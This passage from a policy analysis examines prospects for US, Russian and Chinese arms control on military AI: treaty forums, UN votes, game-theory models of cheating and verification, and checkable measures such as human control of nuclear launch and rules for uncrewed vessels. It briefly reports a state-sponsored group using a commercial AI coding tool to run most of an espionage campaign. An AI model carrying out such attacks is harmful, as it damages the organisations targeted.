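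In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits after the treaty expired. Vorontsov (2025), a Russian Foreign Ministry official, called the initiative "important and timely" in a statement to the General Assembly. *Messages from Moscow* considers the offer empty, since Russia had refused to carry out the treaty's verification measures or to discuss a successor. Sokov (2026), in *P-5 Perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, records that the treaty lapsed without even an informal agreement to keep the limits.

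Later that February, American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations separately in Geneva. The Trump administration wanted a new nuclear agreement that included China, rather than an extension of the old limits on the United States and Russia. *NATO criticises Russian and Chinese nuclear stances* (Gray, 2026) reports that in April all 32 NATO members urged Moscow and Beijing to work with the United States on stability and transparency. The allies thus publicly supported American talks with both rivals, but the NPT conference that followed in New York ended without agreement.

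China refuses three-way nuclear talks on the grounds that it has several hundred warheads while the United States and Russia have several thousand each. Its Foreign Ministry argues that asking China to join at this stage would be neither fair nor reasonable, and that the two largest powers should make deep cuts first. China would rather discuss no first use of nuclear weapons, and proposed an agreement on it in February 2024. Stewart replied that she had many questions about how such a policy fitted China's rapid build-up. She also complained that Beijing had not taken up even a modest American proposal for the two countries to notify each other of missile tests.

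The argument about numbers applies poorly to AI. China is one of the two leading powers in the technology, and a rule that a person must approve a nuclear launch is no harder to follow with a small arsenal than with a large one. Beijing could therefore join three-way talks on AI without contradicting its stated position on warheads. It might still refuse for fear of the precedent, because once the three governments were discussing the control of nuclear weapons, the Americans would probably ask about warhead numbers next.

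Russia's objections are more political. In September 2023 the Biden administration sent Moscow a diplomatic note suggesting ways forward after New START. According to Stewart, Russia rejected it three months later, explicitly citing American support for Ukraine. Russia's 2026 NPT report is less explicit but still makes disarmament depend on the overall military and political situation. Its complaints about NATO are part of that situation. At the NPT conference, Russia attacked a French plan for "forward deterrence" and NATO's nuclear sharing, under which American weapons are based in allied countries. It described both as ways to strengthen a "nuclear fist" aimed at Russia.

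Even so, *Messages from Moscow* points out that the same report lists practical measures Russia intends to continue, including notifications and communication lines. These modest measures date from earlier decades, and Russia evidently finds them worth keeping during a war in which it regards the United States as its enemy's main supporter.

### The Geneva expert group

Russia prefers the expert group that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Russia, China, the United States and nearly all of NATO belong to the treaty. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under it for more than a decade, and since 2017 they have done so through the expert group. For 2024 to 2026, the parties asked the group to draft the elements of an "instrument" by consensus, but left open whether it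 would be legally binding.

The group met for 30 days over the three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the contents the following week at a preparatory meeting, which has an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report includes a common characterisation of the weapons, a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Russia had resisted language like that on control and human judgement for years but accepted it here, presumably because the report imposes no obligations. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

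The convention's review conference, in Geneva from 16 November, was then to decide what to do with the elements. Seven countries proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that some 100 states supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia held up the opening day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It had used the same tactic two years earlier, when its objections to civil society groups forced the convention's annual meeting into informal session, as Varella (2024) described in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

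*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a campaigner for a treaty, gives the fullest account of the final night. At around two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to lack instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors, but an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), confirms that the parties will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and have not committed to binding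 rules.

Løvold understandably blames the consensus rule, which lets one government block all the others. By March, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026) had counted more than 70 states in favour of negotiating on the group's draft. But the rule is also why Russia attends. If supporters of a treaty take the subject elsewhere, as the campaigners now want, they could finish a text without Moscow, and probably without Washington too. Such a treaty might change how other states regard these weapons, but it would not directly reduce the risk of an accident among the United States, China and Russia.

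The group's discussions also address that risk only partly. They centre on humanitarian law, which protects civilians and governs how armies fight, and deal much less with how a war starts. If two uncrewed patrol boats fire on each other with no civilian nearby, both governments could have followed humanitarian law and still find themselves in a war. The convention covers conventional weapons, so it is not the place to deal with nuclear command either.

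### The votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2025 it voted on two resolutions on military AI. One, led by Austria, asked the parties to the Geneva convention to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The other, from the Netherlands and South Korea, convened the informal exchanges of June 2026. Bruun and colleagues give the vote results.

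| | Autonomous weapons | AI in the military domain |
|---|---|---|
| For, against, abstaining | 164, 6, 7 | 167, 5, 5 |
| United States | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | For |
| Other NATO members | Poland and Türkiye abstained, none against | None against or abstaining |

The American votes were a change from 2024, when the Assembly passed resolutions on the same two subjects by 166 votes to 3 and 159 to 2. Russia opposed both, while the United States voted for the one on autonomous weapons. In 2025 the United States was in a minority of five or six with Russia, North Korea and Israel. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American change partly to the new administration.

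The list of sponsors weakens the hope that NATO will prepare a common position. Of the alliance's 32 members, 29 sponsored the resolution on AI in the military domain; only Hungary, Montenegro and the United States did not. The allies therefore largely agree that the UN should discuss military AI, but the United States disagrees. Because the resolution only convened a three-day discussion, the dispute is about whether the UN should deal with the subject at all, rather than about accepting limits on weapons. On that question, Washington is closer to Moscow than to its allies.

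Russia's reasons for voting no differ at least in part from the American ones. The Russian Foreign Ministry objected that the resolution on autonomous weapons dwelt on "challenges" and "negative consequences" and ignored the benefits, and that its loose terminology could disrupt the work in Geneva. The Trump administration's science adviser made clear in September 2026 that the administration dislikes anything resembling global governance of AI. The two governments can easily block a text together despite their different motives, but their shared opposition gives them little to build on in talks of their own.

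### Do Russia and China act together?

Russian and Chinese officials met in Beijing in early 2024 to discuss the military use of AI, and Moscow reported afterwards that their approaches were close. They are close on some questions of procedure. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) notes that both regard the Geneva group as the best forum. In that group, both insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of autonomous weapons when most states wanted to delete it, but so did the United States and Israel.

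China and Russia have diverged on matters other than procedure. China abstained on one of the 2025 resolutions and supported the other, while Russia opposed both. At the June exchanges, China backed a new UN process of the kind that Russia rejects in its paper. At the preparatory meeting in September, the Chinese delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention, minutes after the Russian delegate had repeated that no new restrictions were needed. The two governments consult and don't criticise each other in public, but that falls well short of a joint negotiating position. Washington would gain little by treating them as a single party.

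China's public positions are more flexible than Russia's, but China gives up little by holding them while Russia and the United States block binding rules anyway. Its behavior if a treaty were close to completion is much harder to predict.

### The P5 process

The P5 have met periodically since 2009 to discuss their obligations under the NPT. They look like the natural group for talks on AI and nuclear weapons because there are only five of them, they already hold similar positions on human control, and they include two of the allies Washington would want to consult. Their experts were still meeting in 2024 under Russia's chairmanship, with doctrine and risk reduction on the agenda. Stewart called that a good sign but wanted "more substantive results".

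By 2026 the prospects had worsened. The NPT review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Russia alone had blocked agreement in 2022, but this time several countries were ready to do so and the P5 were divided, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Before the conference, Russia had said in its national report that it would not pursue risk reduction through the P5. For now, that closes the official forum best suited to discussing the nuclear side of military AI. Russia's refusal applies to that group and does not withdraw the statement on human control, so Moscow could repeat the statement elsewhere.

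### One table or two?

The United States could try to bring Russia and China into joint talks, or hold separate talks with each. Separate talks are easier to start because joint talks move only as fast as the most reluctant government allows, and Russia and China each have their own reason for reluctance. If Russia walked out of joint talks over weapons for Ukraine, the talks with China would stop too. Joint talks might also grow beyond three countries, since Russia has long maintained that wider nuclear talks must include Britain and France.

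The case for a three-way forum depends on what the governments want from it. An incident channel needs only two parties. If a Chinese and an American boat exchange fire, a line between Beijing and Washington is useful whether or not Moscow has one. Notifications also need only two parties, and China and Russia already notify each other of missile launches. Shared statements work well enough in pairs too, provided that Washington uses the same words with China and Russia. Otherwise, each may wonder what the other has obtained.

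Limits are different, because the United States has to consider both rivals when it decides whether to hold back. As with NSCAI's proposed pledges, restraint is worthwhile only if the other side is likely enough to hold back too. Suppose holding back alone would harm Washington twice as much as mutual restraint would benefit it. Restraint then makes sense if the probability that the rival refrains is above two-thirds. If Washington puts that probability at 0.8 for both Russia and China, each agreement looks worthwhile by itself. But if the two decide independently, the probability that both refrain is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is below that threshold.

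The example assumes that one defector does as much harm as two, and real governments do not assign such precise numbers. It still shows how two bilateral limits could each seem sound but fail together. A three-way agreement could help if it made each rival's restraint depend on the other's. In the best case, where Russia and China either both comply or both defect, the probability that both comply returns to 0.8. The New START dispute has some of the same logic, because Washington was reluctant to keep limiting itself against Russia alone while China's forces grew.

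Nobody is close to negotiating such limits on military AI, so the advantage of a single forum for all three countries is mostly theoretical at present. Parallel US talks with China and Russia could provide contact, matching statements and incident channels. The talks with China already exist and have a timetable and a promised channel, although economic officials run them. With Russia, the United States has older nuclear communication lines, which Moscow says it will maintain. Russia has also made a statement on human control, but the United States has not yet turned it into a joint statement.

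## Why do rivals hesitate to limit military AI?

Peace in Ukraine or a settlement over Taiwan would make talks easier, but it would not by itself make the three governments willing to limit their military AI. Even on good terms, each could gain by secretly building what the others had given up. To prove it was complying, each would have to let foreigners examine some of its most closely guarded systems. Compliance is harder to prove for AI than it was for warships or missiles, because offices and armed forces use much of the same software. This problem is far greater for limits on weapons than for statements or hotlines, and it hardly arises for a few uses of AI.

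### The temptation to cheat

Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said at a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", according to a Reuters story published in Dawn. He said they want responsible restrictions, but not ones that hold them back while their adversaries press ahead. Neither the United States nor China signed the summit's declaration.

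An illustration with invented numbers shows when an agreement could overcome this. Two states can each deploy a military AI system or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both deploy, each gets 1. A state that deploys secretly while its rival holds back gets 4, so with no risk of detection it does better by cheating. Now let *p* be the probability that the rival catches the cheat and deploys in response, which returns both to 1. Cheating is then worth, on average,

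4(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*.

A state does better by showing restraint when 3 > 4 − 3*p*, or *p* > 1/3. Neither state has to trust the other, and monitoring can miss more than half of all violations.

Arms control is rare, even though it would save both sides the cost of an arms race. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state can nearly always make its weapons programmes visible by opening enough sites to inspectors. Fear of secret cheating therefore cannot fully explain why governments refuse arms control deals.

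### What inspectors learn

One explanation is the transparency-security trade-off, in which an inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an enemy. An inspector checking a base for banned weapons, for example, also sees how the base is defended. Monitoring must therefore be good enough to deter cheating without giving the monitoring state so large an advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

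To add this to the illustration, suppose that exposing secrets to inspectors lowers an honest state's payoff by *kp*, because inspections that catch more cheating also reveal more. A cheating state avoids this loss by doing its real work at hidden sites and showing inspectors little of value. Restraint is now the better choice when 3 − *kp* > 4 − 3*p*, so *p* must exceed 1/(3 − *k*). With *k* = 1, the rival has to catch more than half of all cheating instead of a third. With *k* = 2, *p* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, and even certain detection would only make honesty and cheating equally attractive.

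The result depends on the cheating state keeping its secrets. If it reveals as much as an honest state, both lose the same amount from exposure, and the threshold stays at 1/3. The agreement must still be better than an arms race, so 3 − *kp* must exceed 1, which means *p* must be below 2/*k*. This version, with both a minimum and a maximum level of monitoring, is closer to Coe and Vaynman's model, although their maximum comes from the monitoring state's temptation to exploit what it learns.

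Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of rivalry that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which Washington took as evidence of hidden weapons. Building on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly afraid of being overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have shown them how to reach him.

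Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction. But a factory making airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked whether it had. Britain resisted inspection because its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level". If France found out, it might stop believing that Britain could protect it from Germany.

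The Cold War cases follow the same pattern. Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in SALT I in 1972, after satellites had made it easier to count silos. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they moved on launchers. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The two sides banned the missiles in 1987 after agreeing on narrower inspections.

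Coe and Vaynman picked these cases for their variety, so the cases show that the trade-off can block agreements in very different settings, but not how often it does. The theory also leaves open how much monitoring a government will consider enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate, not figures from seismologists. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

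Daley adds a complication specific to AI. Inspectors can use it to find violations in the records they receive, but also to infer secrets the records were not meant to disclose. In the illustration, tools that raise *p* may therefore also raise *k*.

### When civilian and military technology look alike

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They assessed how easily an outsider can tell each technology's military form from its civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. A technology whose military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart needs closer inspection, and a widely used one gives inspectors more secrets to find. Some technologies changed category over time, so the study has 29 cases.

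| | Few specialised uses | Widespread uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits with several kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft and tanks: limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, which most states accept | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

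Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand combination a "dead zone". Among its five cases, they found only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons, which Washington and Moscow tried three times to restrict between 1978 and 1989, failing each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviets kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban, and the Americans kept refusing. Inspections might have shown what each craft was for, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that disclosing the information could create an unacceptable risk.

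The study also explains SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman. By 1962, American satellites could already find Soviet launch sites, but analysts could not reliably tell military missiles from space rockets, which used the same boosters and pads. By the early 1970s, the military missiles sat in silos and the two kinds of rocket looked different. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better sensors alone were not enough, and monitoring became easier partly because the weapons had changed. This is a problem for monitoring limits on military AI, because satellites cannot show whether a data centre is being used to plan deliveries or air strikes.

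They expect attempts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges" because it falls in the dead zone. A 2025 case shows how little may separate civilian from military use. The American company Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group used its commercial coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Inspecting the tool would not have revealed this use, because it is an ordinary product for programmers.

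Still, the prediction for AI is an extrapolation, because none of Vaynman and Volpe's 29 cases tests it directly. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as stealth and propulsion, partly because states gain little from limiting them, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of much the same sort. They also suggest getting round the problem by governing what states do with a technology instead of what they own. For example, a navy can see on radar whether a rival's uncrewed boats keep their distance, without seeing the software, but it learns of a violation only when the boats come too close.

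### Speed, definitions, companies and war

AI also changes quickly, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that the state of the art may move on before the parties finish negotiating a text. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the faster a state can turn cheating on a signed agreement into a usable weapon, the more closely its rival must watch. Interwar navies had years to notice a new battleship, but a software update could remove the need for human approval from a whole fleet of drones overnight, even if an inspector had found the fleet compliant the day before.

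In a crisis, however, speed gives both sides a reason to cooperate. Experts in a US-Chinese dialogue warned in September that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Washington or Beijing could then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A government that fears being too slow may want to automate its response, but it may also want a way to contact its rival before responding. It can have that without revealing how its weapons work.

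The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) attributes the long dispute over defining autonomous weapons to governments' fear that accepting a definition would restrict their forces. The Geneva expert group adopted a common characterisation of these weapons in September, but in a report that imposes no obligations. Vague terms also make violations hard to prove. If two states promise not to let AI start "major" military actions, and each decides for itself what is major, the chance of proving a violation is close to zero, however good their spies are.

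Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. Any limit on development would therefore have to bind firms that compete with one another and sell the same models to hospitals, banks and armies. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, Camp and Bachman (2025) described this commercial rivalry as one of the main obstacles to cooperation and said that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model had intensified it. Inspection would also be riskier, because a visit to a developer could expose trade secrets as well as military ones. Limits on use would demand less of companies, because an army can require an officer's approval for each strike without the supplier changing its model or showing it to anyone.

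Recent wars have made it seem that rivals would lose more by limiting military AI. Israel used the Lavender targeting software in Gaza, the United States used Anthropic's model Claude in its war with Iran, and both sides in Ukraine have used the front to test drones. Lonergan thinks these demonstrations have underscored the military advantages of AI, and The Conversation argues that the technology is evolving much faster than the rules that might govern it. In the original illustration, if commanders come to believe that secretly deploying a banned system is worth 7 instead of 4, the rival has to catch more than two-thirds of all cheating instead of one-third. Armies at war also have little reason to give up a tool they are using, which is a particular problem for any limit that would apply to Russia now.

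### The case against any agreement with Beijing

Some American analysts believe that Washington should not attempt AI arms control with China at all. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing would want an agreement for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. Second, China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it benefits from anything that slows the leader. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and talent.

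President Trump sometimes sounds sympathetic to this view. The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) on 2 October, about a week after he and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel.

The argument about courts has substance. Coe and Vaynman also think open societies are easier to monitor, and found that American officials in the Cold War considered their country's openness a disadvantage. Suppose a one-third chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. If Beijing would catch 50% of American cheating but Washington only 20% of Chinese cheating, the agreement would deter only the United States. That is a good reason to reject limits that nobody can check, but it does not show that China intends to cheat on every possible agreement. Dodge and Hochberg base that claim mainly on China's record in trade.

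They also cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. But they also say the other powers knew what Germany was doing and lacked the will to respond. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the intrusive supervision of Germany had worked while it lasted. Versailles is therefore better evidence of weak enforcement than of impossible verification. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank where Dodge works, says Washington is also reluctant to act on violations, in its case because it wants to protect the arms control process.

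The illustration has a gap here because it assumes that the victim always responds. If the victim responds to only half the violations it detects, and the cheat keeps its payoff of 4 the rest of the time, the required *p* doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. An American government that signs a limit without deciding how it will respond to a breach therefore makes cheating more attractive, whoever its partner is.

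Dodge and Hochberg argue that verification is impossible because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. According to a closing note, an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section containing this argument. The argument is sound for a cap on AI in general, and it is consistent with Vaynman and Volpe's argument. The second motive they describe, slowing the leader, also applies mainly to agreements that restrict development. Daley makes a similar point without the suspicion of China, arguing that a country that expects a large lead to give it a lasting advantage has no reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

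Denying China technology would not deal with those risks. A China with fewer advanced chips would still have nuclear missiles and uncrewed boats, and perhaps less reliable software to run them. Dodge and Hochberg also concede that existing controls leak, citing a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services.

The best reply to them is that some limits are worth keeping whatever the other side does. Human control of nuclear launch is the clearest example, because copying a rival's automation would only add a second machine that could start a war by mistake. In the illustration, undetected cheating is then worth less than mutual restraint, say 2 instead of 4, so restraint is the better choice even if *p* is zero. Inspectors would not need to enter nuclear command posts, which hold some of the secrets most useful to an enemy.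 Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear field may have more potential than those in other areas of AI or nuclear policy.

NSCAI argued that a promise to do what one would do anyway can still reassure a rival. That argument has an exception, because a government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders may value a system that retaliates without them, as Soviet leaders reportedly did when they built the "dead hand" that Russia inherited.

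Testing is a more everyday example. If the software on a navy's boats misclassifies a sharp turn as an attack, the navy will lose boats and may start a fight it did not want. It therefore benefits from fixing the software even if its rival does not do the same. A ban on autonomous drones does not offer this one-sided benefit, so the sceptics are right to want a reliable way of catching violations before Washington gives anything up.

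## What could be agreed on military AI, and how would it be checked?

Rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave would be the easiest to check, because a rival's crew can see whether the craft follow them. A promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons is almost impossible to check, but most governments would lose little by making it. Promises not to interfere with a rival's nuclear command, to report AI incidents, and to exchange testing methods would be harder to check than the rules for uncrewed craft but easier than the promise of human control.

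Most of the detailed proposals come from two sources. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had both worked at the Pentagon, set out a range of confidence-building measures in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). The other source is a US-Chinese Track 2 dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019. It had met 14 times by June 2026, according to the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts it. In September two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published paired American and Chinese recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Neither government had publicly endorsed them, according to the Reuters story on AsiaOne.

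### Human control of nuclear use

The United States and China already made a minimal version of this promise in the Lima sentence on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The American promise of 2022, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, also covers decisions to end a nuclear war. Horowitz and Scharre would also rule out "dead hand" systems and any other automatic trigger. Without that rule, a government could argue that an automatic system is under human control because a person once switched it on.

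Outsiders can see little beyond published doctrine and officials' statements. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both Washington and Beijing as opaque about AI's role in nuclear command. Governments may struggle to judge even their own compliance. Participants at a meeting recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to add more AI to nuclear command systems.

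The crudest way to cheat is to build a secret automatic trigger. A government could also keep a person in the chain whose approval means very little. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the humans "in the loop" historically included staff who checked the warning system's information and dealt with its faults, as well as someone who decided on a launch. If software replaces the staff, the president still decides, but using information that nobody has independently checked. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may create false confidence in what leaders are shown.

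Jiang wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words for different degrees of automation. They could list the steps that require a person, such as confirming a warning, choosing a response and sending the order. The list would reveal some of their procedures but no codes, locations or software. Inspecting command posts would expose far more secrets, and no nuclear power is likely to allow it.

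Horowitz and Scharre think it would do little harm if a rival broke a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, because most states would sign only if the promise matched what they already did. But they concede that a state afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike might be more likely to strike first itself, or to launch on a false alarm, if it had no automatic means of retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also argues that a country has less reason to take risks with AI the more confident it is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. A promise of human control is therefore more credible from a state with missiles hidden at sea than from one whose whole arsenal is vulnerable.

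Horowitz and Scharre also suggest banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, bombers and other craft designed to return. In 2021 they knew of no state that deployed such weapons, though Russian officers had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber. Observers checking the ban could often see whether an aircraft has a cockpit, but CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) points out that they cannot readily see whether it carries a nuclear weapon.

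### Leaving nuclear command networks alone

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of American and Chinese essays led by Sisson, former US under secretary of defence Colin Kahl proposed adding to the Lima sentence a promise that neither country would use AI to disrupt the other's nuclear command networks. The September recommendations are narrower. Sisson would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on these networks or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

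Under Sisson's rule, a general could still order an AI-assisted attack on a rival's nuclear command, which Kahl's pledge would forbid. Her rule is also harder to check. A government that finds an intruder in its network can study the traces without inspectors and may be able to work out who sent it, but the traces will rarely show whether a person approved the attack. A promise not to interfere with nuclear command, with or without AI, would avoid this problem, though military planners would have to give up more options.

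A state could cheat by working through a proxy, or by planting hidden access and leaving it unused until a war. Spying on a network and preparing to sabotage it can look much the same to the victim, so the text would have to specify whether spying counts as interference. A state might also break the promise by accident. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, notes in the same collection that many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions. An attack meant to cut off a conventional unit could therefore also cut off part of the nuclear force.

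The parties could prevent such mistakes by telling each other which networks are off limits, but that list would be very useful to an attacker. A government that supported a complaint about a violation with evidence would also show the intruder which methods it can detect. A general promise not to interfere would reveal much less, but its scope would be easier to dispute.

### Reporting AI incidents

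Washington and Beijing have endorsed an incident channel without publicly defining an incident. One workable promise would be for each government to tell the other within an hour of discovering that one of its military AI systems has acted outside its orders in a way that could affect the other's forces, territory or networks. Sisson's categories could help with the definition. She separates technical failures from government uses of AI. Technical failures include errors that engineers can identify, errors they cannot, and natural distortion of signals, while government uses may be intentional, accidental or unauthorised. Kahl would turn categories like these into a joint list of failures and incidents. Each side in the dialogue has already published three studies of AI terms, which is some preparation for such a list.

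Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline on which one government could tell another that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The "under investigation" message may be the most useful, because a government could truthfully send it within minutes, before anyone knows the cause. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that such lines work. According to AsiaOne, she said that Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon incident in February 2023, and that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has settled its response, "which may take days if not longer". If leaders approved a standard "under investigation" message in advance, a duty officer could send it without waiting. Beijing would still have to delegate that authority, and nothing it has published suggests that it will.

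Each side could compare the notices it receives with events it has observed. If a drone crossed a border and no notice followed, the other government would have evidence of a violation. It would have no such evidence if a failure left no trace outside the base, so the promise to give notice would be easiest to break when the incident was least dangerous. Sending a drone to test a rival's defences and then reporting an accident would be more damaging, because after one or two such lies the other side would stop believing honest notices.

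Notices would reveal some secrets, and a rival that learns why a system failed could try to make it fail again. A first notice could therefore give the time, the place, the type of system and whether it had stopped, leaving the cause for later. The channel would also need protection against forgery, since AI can imitate an official's voice. Kahl suggests that the two sides agree on ways to verify voice and text, and promise never to fake each other's official communications. He also suggests that the two militaries announce exercises involving AI, such as those with drone swarms, which would let each side practice matching notices to events before a crisis.

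### Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that borrows from the 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement, and NSCAI recommended a similar one in the same year as their proposal. They argue that anyone nearby can see what an uncrewed vessel does, even though nobody can read its code from outside. Their agreement would set rules for encounters between autonomous systems and other forces. It could also include notice of deployments in disputed areas and a way for the two militaries to consult, possibly by hotline.

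Horowitz and Scharre found another model in maritime prize law, which once set out which ships captains far from home could attack, how they had to identify themselves and how they had to treat a captured crew. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to follow these rules, which exposed them to attack, and the rules collapsed. Horowitz and Scharre therefore prefer rules that navies would harm themselves by breaking. For example, if both sides announce that their autonomous vessels will fire only when fired upon, each has a reason not to shoot first.

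Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* that it gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible. CNAS's 2024 study focused on American and Chinese ships and aircraft in the Indo-Pacific. According to the study, outsiders can observe a vessel's position, speed, lights, markings, broadcasts and everyday manoeuvres, and sometimes whether it is armed. They cannot readily tell whether it is steering itself or following a remote operator, how it would respond to an attack, or how many such vessels are in the area.

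A strong reason to write the rules for all uncrewed vessels is that, if they covered only autonomous ones, a government could excuse any violation by claiming that a person had been at the controls. Kahl's proposal that a human must authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters would also be hard to check, because the other crew would see that a boat had held its fire, but not whether it needed permission to shoot. Horowitz and Scharre suggest marking vessels with their degree of autonomy, but acknowledge that nothing would force owners to mark them honestly.

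A checkable promise might require every uncrewed vessel to stay a fixed distance, say 500 metres, from the other side's warships, follow the international collision rules, show agreed lights, broadcast its identity and never fire first. CNAS would add radio frequencies on which crewed ships could reach uncrewed ones, a ban on blinding their navigation sensors, and a signal for loss of control. It would also let either side exempt its vessels from the rules at any time, except for a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. This exemption makes the agreement easier to sign, but a government could suspend the rules when tension makes an accident most likely.

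Horowitz and Scharre also consider closing some areas to autonomous systems. Satellites and patrols could check compliance fairly well, at least for larger vessels. But the most dangerous areas are usually those where states dispute who owns the sea or the airspace, and a government that stays out may seem to be giving up its claim.

A navy could cheat by switching off a vessel's broadcasts, or by ordering a close pass and blaming the software. The rules would reveal few secrets, since they cover behaviour that others can already see. Still, a rival could provoke a vessel to learn how its software reacts, which CNAS calls collecting "stimulative intelligence". The approach also suits Chinese attitudes better than inspection would, because watching a ship at sea does not require China to admit inspectors. According to CNAS, China tends to believe that verification favours the stronger side,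 and to want trust before verification.

### Exchanging test methods

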